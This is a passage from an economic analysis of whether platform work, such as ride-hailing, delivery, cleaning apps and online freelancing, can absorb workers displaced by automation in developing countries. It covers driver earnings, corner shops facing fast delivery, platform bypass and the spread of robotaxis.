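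Platform work can be a temporary buffer only if drivers have formal jobs to move to. If automation reduced hiring for those jobs, drivers would stay on the apps longer while newly displaced workers kept joining. The number of drivers could then grow quickly even if layoffs were modest.

Joining a platform also costs money. In India, 95% of couriers had a smartphone before they signed up and 73% owned a vehicle, according to IDR. Half of those who owned these assets had borrowed to buy them, and almost a third of the borrowers had missed at least one repayment. A dismissed clerk with severance pay can afford a motorbike more easily than a casual labourer who has run out of work. *The New Kids on the Street* (2024), based on interviews with 133 drivers in Hanoi, found that technological skills, social ties and migration status also affected how drivers fared as apps competed with traditional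 motorbike taxis.

### What drivers earn after costs

Drivers pay for their own fuel, repairs and phone data, and often for vehicle rent or loan instalments. These costs take a third of earnings in India and more than half in Kenya, where distances are longer and more drivers rent. Studies that leave them out can be very misleading. Azuara and colleagues, cited in *Wheels of Work*, found in 2019 that platform drivers in Latin America earned about three times the minimum wage before costs. With costs like those in the three-country study, drivers would have kept between 1.3 and 2 times the minimum wage.

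Indian couriers who worked roughly full time grossed 27,814 rupees (about $332) a month and kept 18,761 rupees (about $222), which is similar to pay in sales, services and craft trades. They worked 62 hours a week to earn this. Indonesian drivers worked an average of almost 77 hours a week, including other jobs. Their net earnings were close to those of casual workers, about $154 a month, and well below the $250 that self-employed Indonesians with at least a high school diploma earn.

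Long hours explain much of the apparent advantage of platform work. Adhvaryu and colleagues find that drivers earn more per month than casual or low-skilled workers, but no more per hour and sometimes less. For example, a driver who earns 20% less per hour than a labourer but works 70 hours a week instead of 45 takes home 24% more. Being able to work long hours helps someone who has just lost a salary and needs money quickly, because few informal jobs offer as many hours as a person is willing to work. But drivers give up evenings and weekends to earn the extra income.

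Platform workers in Brazil work 44.8 hours a week, over five hours more than the private sector average, and earn less per hour than other workers, according to a government report covered by The Brazilian Report. Uber drivers in the IDB survey earned around $7 an hour, though pay varied widely between countries.

Whether drivers feel better off depends largely on what they did before. In Kenya, where many had already driven motorcycle taxis without an app, 78% said they now earned more. Indonesian drivers, most of whom had left formal jobs, were the least likely to say so. Platforms seem to raise pay for some informal workers but to pay former formal workers less than they used to earn.

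### What happened to pay when apps reached Viet Nam

Ride-hailing apps reached Viet Nam's provinces at different times between 2014 and 2021. In a study in the book by Arias and colleagues, economists compared how drivers' average hourly pay changed in provinces that had an app and in provinces that did not have one yet. This comes closer to showing what drivers would earn without the apps, which surveys of current drivers can't show.

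They followed pay from three years before an app arrived to three years after, separately for motorbike and car drivers. They adjusted for drivers' age, sex, marital status and education, and for each province's income, population density and immigration. Apps probably first reached rich, crowded cities, where pay might have risen faster anyway.

Motorbike drivers' hourly pay rose and stayed higher, while car drivers' pay rose only briefly. The book charts these effects on a scale from −0.1 to 0.3, in units based on how far platforms had spread, so they don't translate into a percentage raise or an amount in dong.

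Arias and colleagues suggest that apps made motorbike taxis more productive because drivers had waited on street corners for passengers. Taxi companies already had dispatchers and phone lines, so car drivers had less to gain. The car drivers' temporary raise probably came from the bonuses that platforms paid to attract drivers from those companies.

This is good evidence that platforms can raise informal pay, at least for a few years. But a province's average combines drivers who use an app with those who don't. If 60 drivers join an app and earn 20% more while 40 others lose 15%, average pay still rises by 6%. Something like this may have happened, because traditional motorbike and taxi drivers clashed with app drivers over lost income, according to a summary of research by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore. Average pay can also rise if the new drivers are younger or better with smartphones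 than those they replace.

Vietnamese ride-hailing drivers now earn on average 16.6% less than the minimum living standard, and many work 11 hours a day for about $360 a month. These figures come from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and were reported in The Star's *Vietnam ride-hailing drivers trapped between abusive passengers and app algorithms, says data* (2026). They have no comparison group, so they don't contradict the earlier gains in pay, but they suggest that those gains were too small, or faded too much, to give many drivers a decent income.

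### When more drivers join

The buffer view holds only if platforms can take in newcomers without ruining everyone's pay. A researcher told VnExpress that about 600,000 drivers joined Vietnamese ride-hailing apps between 2014 and 2019. VnExpress reported that the growing number of drivers had made the job harder. No study in these countries isolates how much each additional driver lowers the pay of the others.

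A simple calculation shows what to expect. If fares don't change, a driver's gross pay per hour depends on how many trips passengers book and how many drivers share them:

*hourly gross pay* = *fare after commission* × *trips booked per hour* / *drivers online*

Suppose the number of drivers grows by 25%, and shorter waits lead passengers to book 10% more trips. Each driver's trips per hour and gross pay then fall by 12% (1.10 / 1.25 = 0.88).

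Net pay falls by a larger percentage than gross pay because some costs stay the same when drivers make fewer trips. A driver who grosses 100 and spends 20 on fuel and 20 on motorbike rent keeps 60. If her gross falls to 88, she spends 17.6 on fuel but still pays 20 in rent, so she keeps 50.4, which is 16% less. Newly displaced workers who rent or borrow to get started therefore stand to lose the largest share of their pay from crowding.

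Platforms could prevent this by limiting entry, but that would shut out newly displaced workers. So a rise in hourly pay on a platform is poor evidence that it has become a better refuge, unless it is still accepting new workers.

Crowding could explain why the gain for Vietnamese car drivers was brief, but the end of bonuses could explain it equally well. Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab in 2018, and Grab has dominated the Vietnamese market since. A company with fewer rivals has less need to pay bonuses, however many drivers there are.

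### Who gains from the platform's control

Platforms' control over fares and trips could hold down drivers' pay. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Uber as its main case. Uber manages about 9 million drivers with software and can see all their trips, while each driver sees only his own. Drivers whose ratings fall too low can lose their accounts.

The World Bank argues that this gives platforms monopsony power, which is the power of a dominant buyer of labour to pay less than workers would get if several companies competed for them. In the standard theory, such an employer pays

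*wage* = *value of an extra hour of work* × *ε* / (1 + *ε*)

Here *ε* measures how readily workers leave when pay falls. If a 1% pay cut reduces hours worked by 4%, *ε* is 4 and workers get 80% of the value they add. If it reduces hours by only 2%, *ε* is 2 and they get 67%.

Automation could make this worse. Drivers can refuse low pay more easily when factories and offices are hiring. If those jobs disappear, fewer drivers will leave after a pay cut, and the company can keep more of what they produce. Working for several apps at once offers some protection, but only 10% to 12% of drivers in India and Indonesia do so, compared with 41% in Kenya.

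Most of the World Bank's examples come from high-income countries, and they are company rules and court rulings rather than measurements of lost pay. They show that Uber has power over drivers, but not how much it uses that power to lower their earnings. The World Bank also accepts that software can be fairer than a human manager because it applies the same rules to everyone, but objects that drivers can't see how the software makes decisions and can do little to challenge them.

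Evidence from Kenya shows more directly how a platform's control over drivers can affect the buffer. Of the drivers who had stopped using the platform, 48% had left because the company terminated their accounts. Nearly half of former drivers went back to motorcycle taxi work without an app, and only 30% earned more than before. Former drivers could still fall back on traditional informal work, but on worse terms. Some may have lost their accounts for reasons that would also hurt their earnings elsewhere, such as dangerous driving, so the platform's decision may not explain the whole loss.

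Grab's account is much more favourable. Tan, its co-founder, points to the company's $3.2 billion in loans and the 5.5% rise in drivers' hourly earnings in 2025. He adds that Grab considers relief case by case if a borrower's earnings stop. More than 1.5 million drivers completed at least one of its training courses in 2025.

Tan has an obvious interest in these figures, but independent research makes part of his account plausible. In Indonesia, 26% of drivers opened a bank account and 13% got bank loans because of their platform work. Adhvaryu and colleagues found no such improvement in India and Kenya, perhaps because most drivers there already had access to banks or mobile money.

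Drivers' hourly earnings have risen, but their share of what passengers pay may have fallen. Suppose passengers used to pay 100 for an hour of trips, of which drivers got 80. If passengers now pay 110 and drivers get 84.4, drivers earn 5.5% more, but their share has fallen from 80% to about 77%. Both drivers and the company would have gained, but the company would have gained proportionally more. To judge whether Grab's growing control leaves its drivers worse off, outsiders would need to know what passengers paid, what drivers spent on fuel and repairs, and what people earned for similar work elsewhere.

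### Whether platforms bring formal status

Platforms hold data that governments could use to insure drivers, but the OECD's *Informality and Globalisation* calls their effect on formal employment so far "rather disappointing". Only a third of the Uber drivers in the IDB survey contributed to a pension. In Indonesia, 31% of platform drivers had the subsidised health insurance that the government provides for poorer people, and fewer took part in schemes that require monthly contributions. Taxpayers therefore cover some of the risks that a formal employer would share.

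Arias and colleagues report that informal workers in Indonesia who use the internet in their main jobs earn almost as much as formal workers who don't, but most of these informal workers have no insurance or pension. The group includes online sellers as well as drivers.

Courts and lawmakers in some rich countries have extended employment protections to platform workers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage and paid leave, and a Dutch court declared Uber an employer. Spain passed a law requiring delivery companies to treat couriers as employees. The World Bank reports that, in response to such measures, Deliveroo left Spain, some platforms hired drivers through subcontractors, and others lobbied for a status between employee and self-employed.

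India's social security code, in force since November 2025, requires platforms to pay 1% to 2% of their turnover into a fund for gig workers but, like Malaysia's law, does not make them employees. A Mexican reform that took effect in June 2025 went further, giving drivers employee status and social insurance if their monthly earnings reach the minimum wage. Those who earn less have more limited protection.

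Under a rule like Mexico's, a dismissed clerk who drives full time could regain much of the insurance she lost. Such a rule would do less for people who drive a few evenings a week to supplement a low wage. Most drivers in the IDB survey work part time, often between 10 and 30 hours a week.

The ILO adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding global standard for platform work, in June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. It covers both formal and informal workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Governments that ratify it must ensure that companies classify workers mainly by how they work and are paid. Some rights, such as a safe workplace and collective bargaining, apply even to workers who are genuinely self-employed. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, so this one is unlikely to bind any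 government before mid-2027.

Tan wants governments to judge platforms by how stable workers' earnings are and whether workers can get credit, rather than by how many gain formal status. These measures are useful, but they also suit a company that would have to pay for formal status. They leave out protection against injury, and a driver with steady earnings and a loan still has no income if she breaks her leg.

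Social insurance could make platform work a better fallback for people who lose formal jobs, but it may also change which workers platforms accept. If a platform had to pay a fixed contribution for every driver, it would have reason to accept a few full-time drivers rather than many occasional ones. Contributions based on trips or turnover, as in India, avoid most of this problem because adding a driver doesn't raise the platform's contributions unless passengers book more trips.

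## How platforms affect small shops, labour brokers and household services

Drivers and couriers make up a small part of informal work. In India alone, unincorporated trading businesses, such as corner shops and market stalls, employed 42.5 million people in 2025, according to the National Statistics Office's *Annual Survey of Unincorporated Sector Enterprises (ASUSE) 2025*. Many others clean homes, do repairs or take manual work by the day. Workers displaced by automation could turn to any of these trades, so how well informal work can absorb them depends on how platforms affect these trades as well as driving and delivery.

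### From the factory to the corner shop

In India, packaged goods usually go from the manufacturer to a distributor, whose salespeople visit corner shops (*kiranas*) to take orders. Some shopkeepers buy from a wholesaler instead. The shops then sell to people who live nearby. Each kind of platform replaces a different part of this chain.

| Platform | What it replaces | What changes for the shopkeeper |
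|---|---|---|
| Online shops | The corner shop, and often the distributor | Loses some sales, mostly of planned purchases |
| Fast grocery delivery | The corner shop, and often the distributor | Loses some small, urgent purchases too |
| Ordering apps for shopkeepers | The wholesaler or the distributor's salesperson | Keeps the customers and gets a new supplier |

Fast delivery companies promise groceries within minutes from small warehouses called dark stores. Several manufacturers have started to supply these companies directly, which bypasses the salespeople who go from shop to shop. India's distributors have complained to the competition regulator about the delivery companies, as Outlook Business' *AICPDF Urges CCI to Investigate Quick Commerce Platforms Over Predatory Pricing Allegations* reports.

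Ordering apps compete with shopkeepers' suppliers and do not replace the shopkeepers. Companies such as Wasoko in Kenya and MaxAB in Egypt deliver stock ordered by phone, so shopkeepers do not need to travel to a wholesaler. This could help a displaced worker open a shop, because she would not need to know any wholesalers. But the business has been hard to sustain. Wasoko and MaxAB merged in 2024, and MarketForce closed its ordering service in Kenya the same year. Shopkeepers who rely on an app may have to go back to wholesalers if it closes.

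### When convenience chains came to Mexico

Fast delivery is too new for anyone to know its long-run effect on small shops. Convenience chains such as 7-Eleven are a useful parallel, because they also sell drinks, snacks and other packaged goods to people who want them quickly. In Mexico, these chains grew from fewer than 2,000 stores to more than 23,000 in two decades.

*Surviving Competition* (Talamas Marcos, 2023) uses censuses from 1999 to 2019 to measure how the arrival of chain stores affected small shops. Chains, like robots, tend to arrive where business is good. To correct for this, the paper uses two advantages that matter to chains but not to corner shops: wide streets, which bring in drivers, and other stores of the same chain in nearby cities, which can share warehouses and trucks with a new store. A chain was more likely to open where it had both advantages, for reasons unrelated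 to how well local shops were doing.

When a neighbourhood went from no chain stores to the average number, about seven, the number of small shops fell by 15%. This was because 16% fewer new shops opened; existing shops did not close more often than before.

This matters a great deal for the buffer, because a displaced worker who wants to run a shop has to open one. Most existing owners kept their businesses, and each shop's revenue, profits and other measures fell by no more than 7% on average. But the total hours worked in a neighbourhood's shops and the shops' total profits both fell by between 20% and 30%. A survey of shopkeepers would have missed the people who never opened a shop.

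Shops kept most of their customers, who came 9% less often and bought 10% less. Households spent 15% less there on packaged goods such as soft drinks and milk, but as much as before on fresh food, which owners often buy from central markets every day. Many shopkeepers also let neighbours pay later, and shops provide 69% of the credit for food and drink among the poorest fifth of families. A newcomer can also buy fresh vegetables at the market, but may not know which neighbours will repay their debts.

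The chains also created jobs, whose wages made up for most of the profits that shop owners lost. However, these jobs go only to people the chains choose to hire, while anyone with a front room and some stock can open a shop. The gains went mainly to richer households. The Inter-American Development Bank's *What Are the Welfare Effects of Large Firms Crowding Out Microenterprises* estimates an overall gain of 1.6% for the richest households and a loss of 0.5% for the poorest, who prefer small shops.

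Foreign supermarkets had similar effects on Mexican traders. Atkin, Faber and Gonzalez-Navarro (2015), in *Retail Globalization and Household Welfare*, found little change in average local incomes or employment after a supermarket opened, although people in traditional retail lost income. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they estimated that the average household gained the equivalent of 6.2% of its income, mostly from cheaper goods and more choice. Households can spend some of the savings on haircuts, repairs or street food, so some informal work lost in shops may reappear in other trades.

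### Indian corner shops and fast delivery

Small shops are common in poorer countries, and each has so few customers that losing even a small number can hurt it. *Fragmented Markets and the Proliferation of Small* reports one store for every 100 people in Mexico and one for every 80 in Indonesia, compared with one for every 2,200 in the United States.

In India, the losses seem to be concentrated in big cities. JP Morgan surveyed 50 grocery shops in parts of suburban Mumbai that have more than half of the city's dark stores. Kohli reports in *Sales dip at 60% of Mumbai's offline grocery as quick commerce grows* that 60% had lost sales and most blamed fast delivery. These shops face about as much competition from dark stores as any in the country, so the survey is weak evidence about shops in small towns.

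Nationally, fast delivery still has a small share of the market. *Quick Commerce Grows 4x Faster Than Traditional Ecommerce* (2026) puts its sales at 1.08 trillion rupees and counts 5,026 dark stores, compared with roughly 12 million *kiranas* (corner shops). *Kiranas Dominate India's Grocery Market Despite Quick Commerce Rise* (2026) reports that corner shops made about 91% of grocery sales in 2025 and forecasts a share of about 86% in 2030. If that forecast is right, their sales will grow as long as the grocery market grows by more than about 6% over the five years.

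The distributors' federation makes the much more alarming claim that fast delivery has shut down about 200,000 *kiranas*, according to Outlook Business' *Nearly 2 Lakh Kirana Stores Close*. The federation has an interest in a high figure because its members lose business when shops close or manufacturers bypass them. Even if the figure is right, it is less than 2% of shops and leaves out any that opened. Judging by Mexico, a count of closures could also miss the main effect.

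The official survey counts all unincorporated traders, including wholesalers and clothes shops as well as grocers. The table combines the survey's annual results with those in the National Statistics Office's *Quarterly Bulletin of Unincorporated Sector Enterprises* (2026).

| Period | Trading businesses (millions) | Workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to September 2024 | 22.8 | 39.8 |
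| All of 2025 | 24.2 | 42.5 |
| April to June 2025 | 25.2 | 44.1 |
| October to December 2025 | 23.3 | 39.9 |
| April to June 2026 | 23.2 | 39.6 |

Trade grew by about 6% between the two annual surveys, while fast delivery was spreading. But in the year to April–June 2026, the number of trading businesses fell by 8% and the number of workers by 10%.

Part of this fall may be due to a new classification of industries, which the statisticians adopted in 2026. It may have moved some businesses from trade to services, where the number of businesses jumped by 21%. However, most of the fall had happened by the last quarter of 2025, before the change. Quarterly figures also come from smaller samples and can vary with the seasons, so it is too early to call this a lasting decline or to blame delivery apps for it.

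The total number of unincorporated businesses, including those in manufacturing and services, rose by 9% over the same year. If people did leave trade, or chose not to enter it, they may have gone into other small businesses instead.

In 2024, the brokerage Elara expected that fast delivery could force 20% to 25% of *kiranas* to shut. Official figures show no decline on that scale, and India had slightly more trading businesses in mid-2026 than in 2023–24. Elara also said that consumer goods companies had cut shopkeepers' margins from 18–20% before the pandemic to 10–12%, according to The Week's *Kirana stores survived the supermarket boom* (2024). A shopkeeper whose margin falls from 19% to 11% has to sell 73% more to earn the same amount. An established shop may survive this if its owner accepts a lower income, but a displaced worker would have less reason to open one.

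The spread of fast delivery may slow. *Quick Commerce Hits Saturation in Metros, Profitability Challenged* (Abrar, 2026) reports the brokerage Bernstein's view that the largest cities already have more dark stores than can make a profit. The companies could close some of these stores or raise prices, and either would help nearby shops.

### Finding manual work through a platform

For plumbers, painters and other manual workers, a matching platform replaces the labour broker with a searchable list, which might help displaced workers who lack contacts.

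Jones and Sen (2025), in *The Gendered Impact of Digital Jobs Platforms*, tested this in Mozambique with graduates of technical and vocational colleges. They texted a random group of graduates an invitation to join two existing platforms. Clients use Biscate to look for people to do informal manual tasks, while Emprego advertises formal jobs.

People who join a platform may be more determined to find work than those who don't, and would do better anyway. Jones and Sen therefore invited graduates at random and compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. If, for example, 50% of the invited graduates joined and 30% of the others did, and the invited group's employment rate was 2 points higher, the invitation would have led 20 in every 100 to join and 2 to find work. Joining would then have helped about one in ten of those who joined because they were invited.

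The invitations led more graduates to sign up but had no significant effect on employment overall. In a simple comparison, users of both platforms had better results than non-users, but this was probably because of the kind of people who joined rather than any help from the platforms.

Some groups may have gained. UNU-WIDER's *Digital platforms and job search*, an account of the same trial, reports longer hours and higher pay for women trained in certain trades, while the 2025 article finds moderate benefits for the average man. Both findings could be true, but apparent effects on subgroups often arise by chance when the overall effect is close to zero.

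Where local painters are already short of work, listing another one on a platform mostly changes who gets the next job. The graduates in Mozambique were also young and just starting their careers. A dismissed factory mechanic with 20 years of experience might gain more from being able to show strangers what he can do.

Platforms may be more useful when a crisis disrupts the usual ways of finding work. In *Digital labour platforms as shock absorbers*, Jones and Manhique examined all the records of a platform for manual freelancers in Mozambique and found that demand for tasks per worker rose after COVID-19 arrived. Elsewhere, lockdowns destroyed informal jobs faster than formal ones. But the records cover only the platform, so the rise may reflect customers moving there from street corners and brokers, leaving other workers with less work.

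### Why a cleaner and her client may leave the platform

Platform bypass, where worker and customer deal directly to avoid the fee, pays most when the same two people meet often.

Suppose a household books a weekly cleaning through a platform for 30. The platform keeps 20%, or 6, and the cleaner gets 24. If the household pays her 27 directly, it saves 3 a week and she earns 3 more, which comes to 150 each over 50 cleanings. Any direct price between 24 and 30 would leave both with more money.

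They would also lose whatever the platform provides, such as insurance, help with disputes or a replacement when the cleaner is ill. If the household values these services at 4 a week, it will leave only for a price below 26. The cleaner wants more than 24, so they can agree on 25. If the services are worth more than 6 to the household, no price suits both, and they stay. Enache and Rhodes (2025), in *Platform Disintermediation with Repeated Transactions*, derive the same condition in a formal model, in which a repeat transaction stays on the platform if the platform's convenience is worth more than its margin.

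For home cleaning, a platform tends to become less useful over time. After a few visits, the household trusts the cleaner and she knows what it wants, so neither has much use for ratings. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The limits of uberization* therefore predicts that they will soon stop using the platform.

Rides are different because the passenger needs a new match each time, as yesterday's driver is probably across town. Avoiding a 20% fee on a fare of 5 saves only 1, and finding an available driver nearby is easily worth that much. The exception is a regular trip, such as a child's ride to school, which a family can arrange with one driver for months.

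Even one-off jobs can move off the platform, because a driver and a customer can cancel the booking after they are matched and settle in cash. *Platform Leakage* used location data from an on-demand delivery service that gradually introduced commissions for its drivers. Detected bypass doubled, rising by nearly four percentage points. This implies an increase from roughly 4% to 8%, so most deliveries stayed on the platform.

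### A platform that cleaners did not leave

Evidence on home cleaning is less clear than the theory. In one study of a European platform, economists found that 66% of customers left the platform after a typical cleaning, but 74% left after their cleaner's last job there. They inferred that departing cleaners took clients with them, and that the platform would have hosted 24% more cleanings if cleaners and customers had not arranged work outside it.

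By contrast, Astashkina, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *A Disquieting Lack of Evidence for Disintermediation in a Home-Cleaning Platform*, found no evidence that cleaners in Moscow were taking clients off the platform, although it took between 20% and 40% of each payment. The platform's app recorded, often dozens of times a day, how far cleaners were from every home they had cleaned. If a cleaner had kept working for a household privately, her phone should have kept appearing near the home after her last official booking there. Phones appeared near homes after the last booking even less often than they did on cleaners' ordinary days off.

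Astashkina and colleagues calculate that at most one in 83 relationships ended with the cleaner and client bypassing the platform. This assumes that the app was running during at least a tenth of any secret cleanings. If nearly every cleaner who worked in secret closed the app first, the bypassing could not be detected in the data.

The way the platform assigned work may explain the result. Households typically booked again after about two weeks, but almost any cleaner could claim almost any job, so 90% of the pairs of cleaners and households met only once, and only 0.5% met ten or more times. Cleaners therefore had few regular clients to take with them.

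Whether workers and clients bypass a platform therefore depends on how often the same people meet, which the platform can influence. If it sends a different cleaner each time, it protects its commission but stops workers from building the regular clientele that would let them leave. This would weaken the buffer more than the commission alone does, because a cleaner who lost her account would have no customers of her own.

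### How much of this work platforms can capture

Rides suit platforms best, because passengers keep needing to be matched with new drivers. It is harder for platforms to keep household service customers who want the same person back, as many do with childcare or cooking. A repair may happen only once, but the bill can be large enough to make it worth arranging the job off the platform. A 20% fee on a repair costing 200 is 40, and the plumber and the household can agree during the visit to avoid the fee and split the saving.

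Households buy groceries repeatedly too, but they can't bypass the delivery company by dealing directly with its rider, because the rider doesn't own the stock. For protection, small shops depend instead on being close by, selling fresh food and giving credit.

When customers leave the platform and hire their cleaner or cook directly, the platform resembles a labour broker who earns a fee for an introduction. The worker returns to ordinary informal work, but now has a client. A displaced clerk with no contacts could use the platform to find her first few households, then work for them directly and keep the full price. The platform would then make informal work easier to enter without taking it over.

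Platforms can respond to the risk of being bypassed by charging more at the start. In Enache and Rhodes's model, suppose a household would pay up to 40 for each of two cleanings booked through the platform, including 5 for the convenience, and the cleaner charges 24. The platform can charge 40 each time if the household can't hire the cleaner directly. If the household can, it won't pay more than 29 for the second cleaning, because it could pay the cleaner 24 and lose only 5 in convenience. But the platform can charge 51 for the first cleaning and still collect 80 in total.

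This works only if households expect to book again. Those that want a single cleaning would refuse to pay 51, so the platform must lower the first price or lose them. If it charges workers for the introduction instead, displaced workers pay when they are looking for their first clients and have the least money.

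## Whether platform work will itself be automated

A cleaner may leave a platform once she has regular clients, but the company may also stop needing workers if machines can do their jobs. The strongest version of the competing view is that companies first bring informal workers onto an app and then replace them with machines.

Bringing informal drivers onto an app could make them easier to replace. At one of Jakarta's old stands, a passenger haggled with a particular driver. On an app, she orders a ride, and the software could send her a driverless car instead. The company already has the customers, the prices and the records of past trips. Arias and colleagues also think the large scale of platforms may speed up automation.

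Online work is different because a client who needs a translation can go straight to a chatbot, which replaces both the freelancer and the platform.

### Online freelancing since ChatGPT

A dismissed clerk with a computer could look for writing, translation or simple coding jobs on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Freelancers in poorer countries have often won this work by charging less than people in rich ones, but generative AI can now do many of the same tasks for even less.

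Most studies compare freelancers in occupations whose work AI tools can do with those in other occupations, before and after the tools appeared. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* summarises research which found that, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, writers on Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, or about 3% less per job. Demirci and colleagues, cited in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found larger drops in demand. Job postings for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with work that is harder to automate, and postings for image creation fell by 17%.

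AI can also help freelancers before it hurts them. *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that translators lost work and income after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained both. In the study's model, AI reduces what clients will pay for human work, but it also reduces the time and effort the work takes.

A simplified example shows how freelancers' gains from AI can turn into losses. Suppose the most any client would pay for a job is 100, and a freelancer values the time and effort it takes at 40, a gap of 60. If the number of competing freelancers is fixed, the amount of work each one does is proportional to this gap. An early AI tool lowers the 100 to 90 and the 40 to 20, so the gap widens to 70 and each freelancer does 17% more work. A better tool lowers the figures to 60 and 10, so the gap narrows to 50 and each freelancer does 17% less work than before AI. The study found this sequence in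 some online markets, where freelancers gained from the first version of ChatGPT and lost from the next.

Newcomers to platform work, who would include displaced clerks, seem to be in the weakest position. Teutloff and colleagues, also cited in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found the steepest declines in short jobs, which are an obvious way for newcomers to start. In fields where AI mostly helps people, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices. Experience did not protect freelancers whose work AI could replace. Research cited in *From Producing to Validating* (2026) found that top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations did no better than others.

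These estimates mostly describe the early effects of tools that are much weaker than today's. The losses are probably larger now.

### Freelancers in Kenya and South Asia

*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) models how AI could affect writing, transcription, virtual assistance and software development. The model predicts that AI will greatly change how freelancers do all four kinds of work but pose a smaller threat to their livelihoods, partly because it also saves time on unpaid tasks.

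For example, a freelancer might earn $300 for 30 hours of paid work and spend another 10 hours looking for jobs, which comes to $7.50 an hour. If AI cuts her pay by 10% but halves her unpaid time, she earns $7.71 an hour. But she earns $30 less in total unless she finds more work to fill the five hours she saves.

Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20. They reported growing competition, and how much they worried about losing work depended partly on whether they had learned new skills or found good ways to use AI. The sample is small and would miss people who had already given up freelancing.

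*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, describes a related problem it calls the "adoption bind". Freelancers use the same AI tools that clients could use instead of hiring them. A writer who avoids AI may lose jobs to faster rivals. But if everyone uses it, each job takes less time, and there may not be enough jobs to keep everyone busy.

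Evidence on formal hiring in South Asia, including India, suggests that more people may soon be looking for platform work. The World Bank reports that generative AI has reduced monthly job listings by about 20% in the most exposed white-collar occupations where AI can readily replace workers. Listings slowed more at firms with foreign owners or customers than at local firms. Graduates who can't find these jobs might once have turned to freelancing, but AI has reduced demand there too. Arias and colleagues report that women are more exposed than men to displacement by AI, and that the gap is especially large in the Philippines.

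Data labelling is a partial exception, because AI developers need people to tag the images and text they use to train models. The World Bank finds that data entry and analysis make up a larger share of AI-related vacancies in developing countries other than China than in rich countries. But AI can also do some of this work. The World Bank's researchers used AI models to label data for their 2026 report.

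### Where driverless taxis operate

The world's commercial fleet of driverless taxis is small but more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 cars in roughly 20 cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

Two Chinese companies had about 5,100 robotaxis between them by the autumn of 2026. Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to 每日经济新闻's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 at the end of October, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). About 600 of WeRide's robotaxis were in the Middle East, up from about 400 three months earlier.

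Companies that built their business on human drivers are already offering driverless rides, as the strongest version of the platform view predicts, though they have started mostly in rich cities. WeRide, whose partners include Uber and Grab, serves Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Singapore, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026). Uber and other partners have committed to deploying more than 4,000 Pony.ai cars.

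Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, though it was only testing in some of them. According to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), its driverless trips in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in one quarter, and it doubled its fleet in Dubai.

In Wuhan, many of its cars stopped unexpectedly in late March 2026, and it suspended commercial service across the city. In November it was still testing there to prepare for a gradual return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Regulators told the industry to carry out safety checks, and several companies slowed their expansion.

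These fleets are tiny compared with the number of human drivers. If each of the 5,100 cars replaced two drivers, the total would be about 10,000 worldwide, whereas Gojek alone had an estimated 3.1 million drivers.

Automated delivery is more limited. Shenzhen is adding fixed drone routes for parcels and medical supplies, according to EconoTimes' *China Expands Driverless Robotaxis and Medical Drone Routes* (2026). A drone that flies between landing pads can replace part of a courier's trip, but someone may still have to carry the parcel to the door.

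### What has happened to human drivers

The first signs of an effect on drivers come from American cities served by Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. Drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to data from the company Gridwise cited by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. A drivers' union in Atlanta also blames Waymo for lower pay, Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*. Neither report proves that Waymo is the cause, because fares, commissions and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time, and the union has an interest in the claim.

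Driverless cars do have enough of the market to affect human drivers, though. The research firm YipitData estimates that they take 15% of spending on rides in Los Angeles and San Francisco (cited in Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). If total spending had stayed the same, human drivers would have lost 15% of their business. If driverless cars had attracted enough new passengers to raise spending by 10%, drivers would have lost only 6.5% (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935).

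Driverless fleets still need people to clean and repair the cars and to help them remotely when they get stuck. But a company chooses whom it hires for these jobs, whereas ride-hailing apps have often accepted almost anyone with a suitable vehicle.

### When a machine is cheaper than a driver

Arias and colleagues distinguish between what technology can do and what is worth paying for. They find that robots in lower-income countries are economically viable only in industries, such as rubber and plastics, that can use cheap, simple ones. Cambodia and Myanmar have many routine factory jobs that machines could do, but wages are too low for automation to save much.

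The same test applies to driving. A machine is worth buying when its yearly cost is lower than what the company would pay people for the same work:

*break-even pay per driver* = (*car price* / *years of use* + *yearly running costs*) / *drivers replaced*

Baidu's RT6 driverless car cost 204,600 yuan in 2024, or about $30,500. If it lasts six years, it loses about $5,100 in value each year. At Pony.ai, this loss of value makes up about half the cost of running a car, and the rest includes electricity, insurance, repairs and support staff (刘, 2026, *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*). If the same is true of the RT6, it costs about $10,200 a year in total. A car that can work day and night might replace two full-time drivers, so it would save money if each driver cost more than about $5,100 a year.

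In a rich city, drivers cost far more than that. A full-time worker on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns about $15,100 a year. The machine would be cheaper than a driver there even if it cost twice as much to buy and run.

In a poor city, people are still cheaper than self-driving cars. Full-time Indian couriers gross about $4,000 a year and pay for their own motorbikes out of that. Because they work 62-hour weeks, one car would probably replace fewer than two of them, which further raises the courier pay at which a car would break even.

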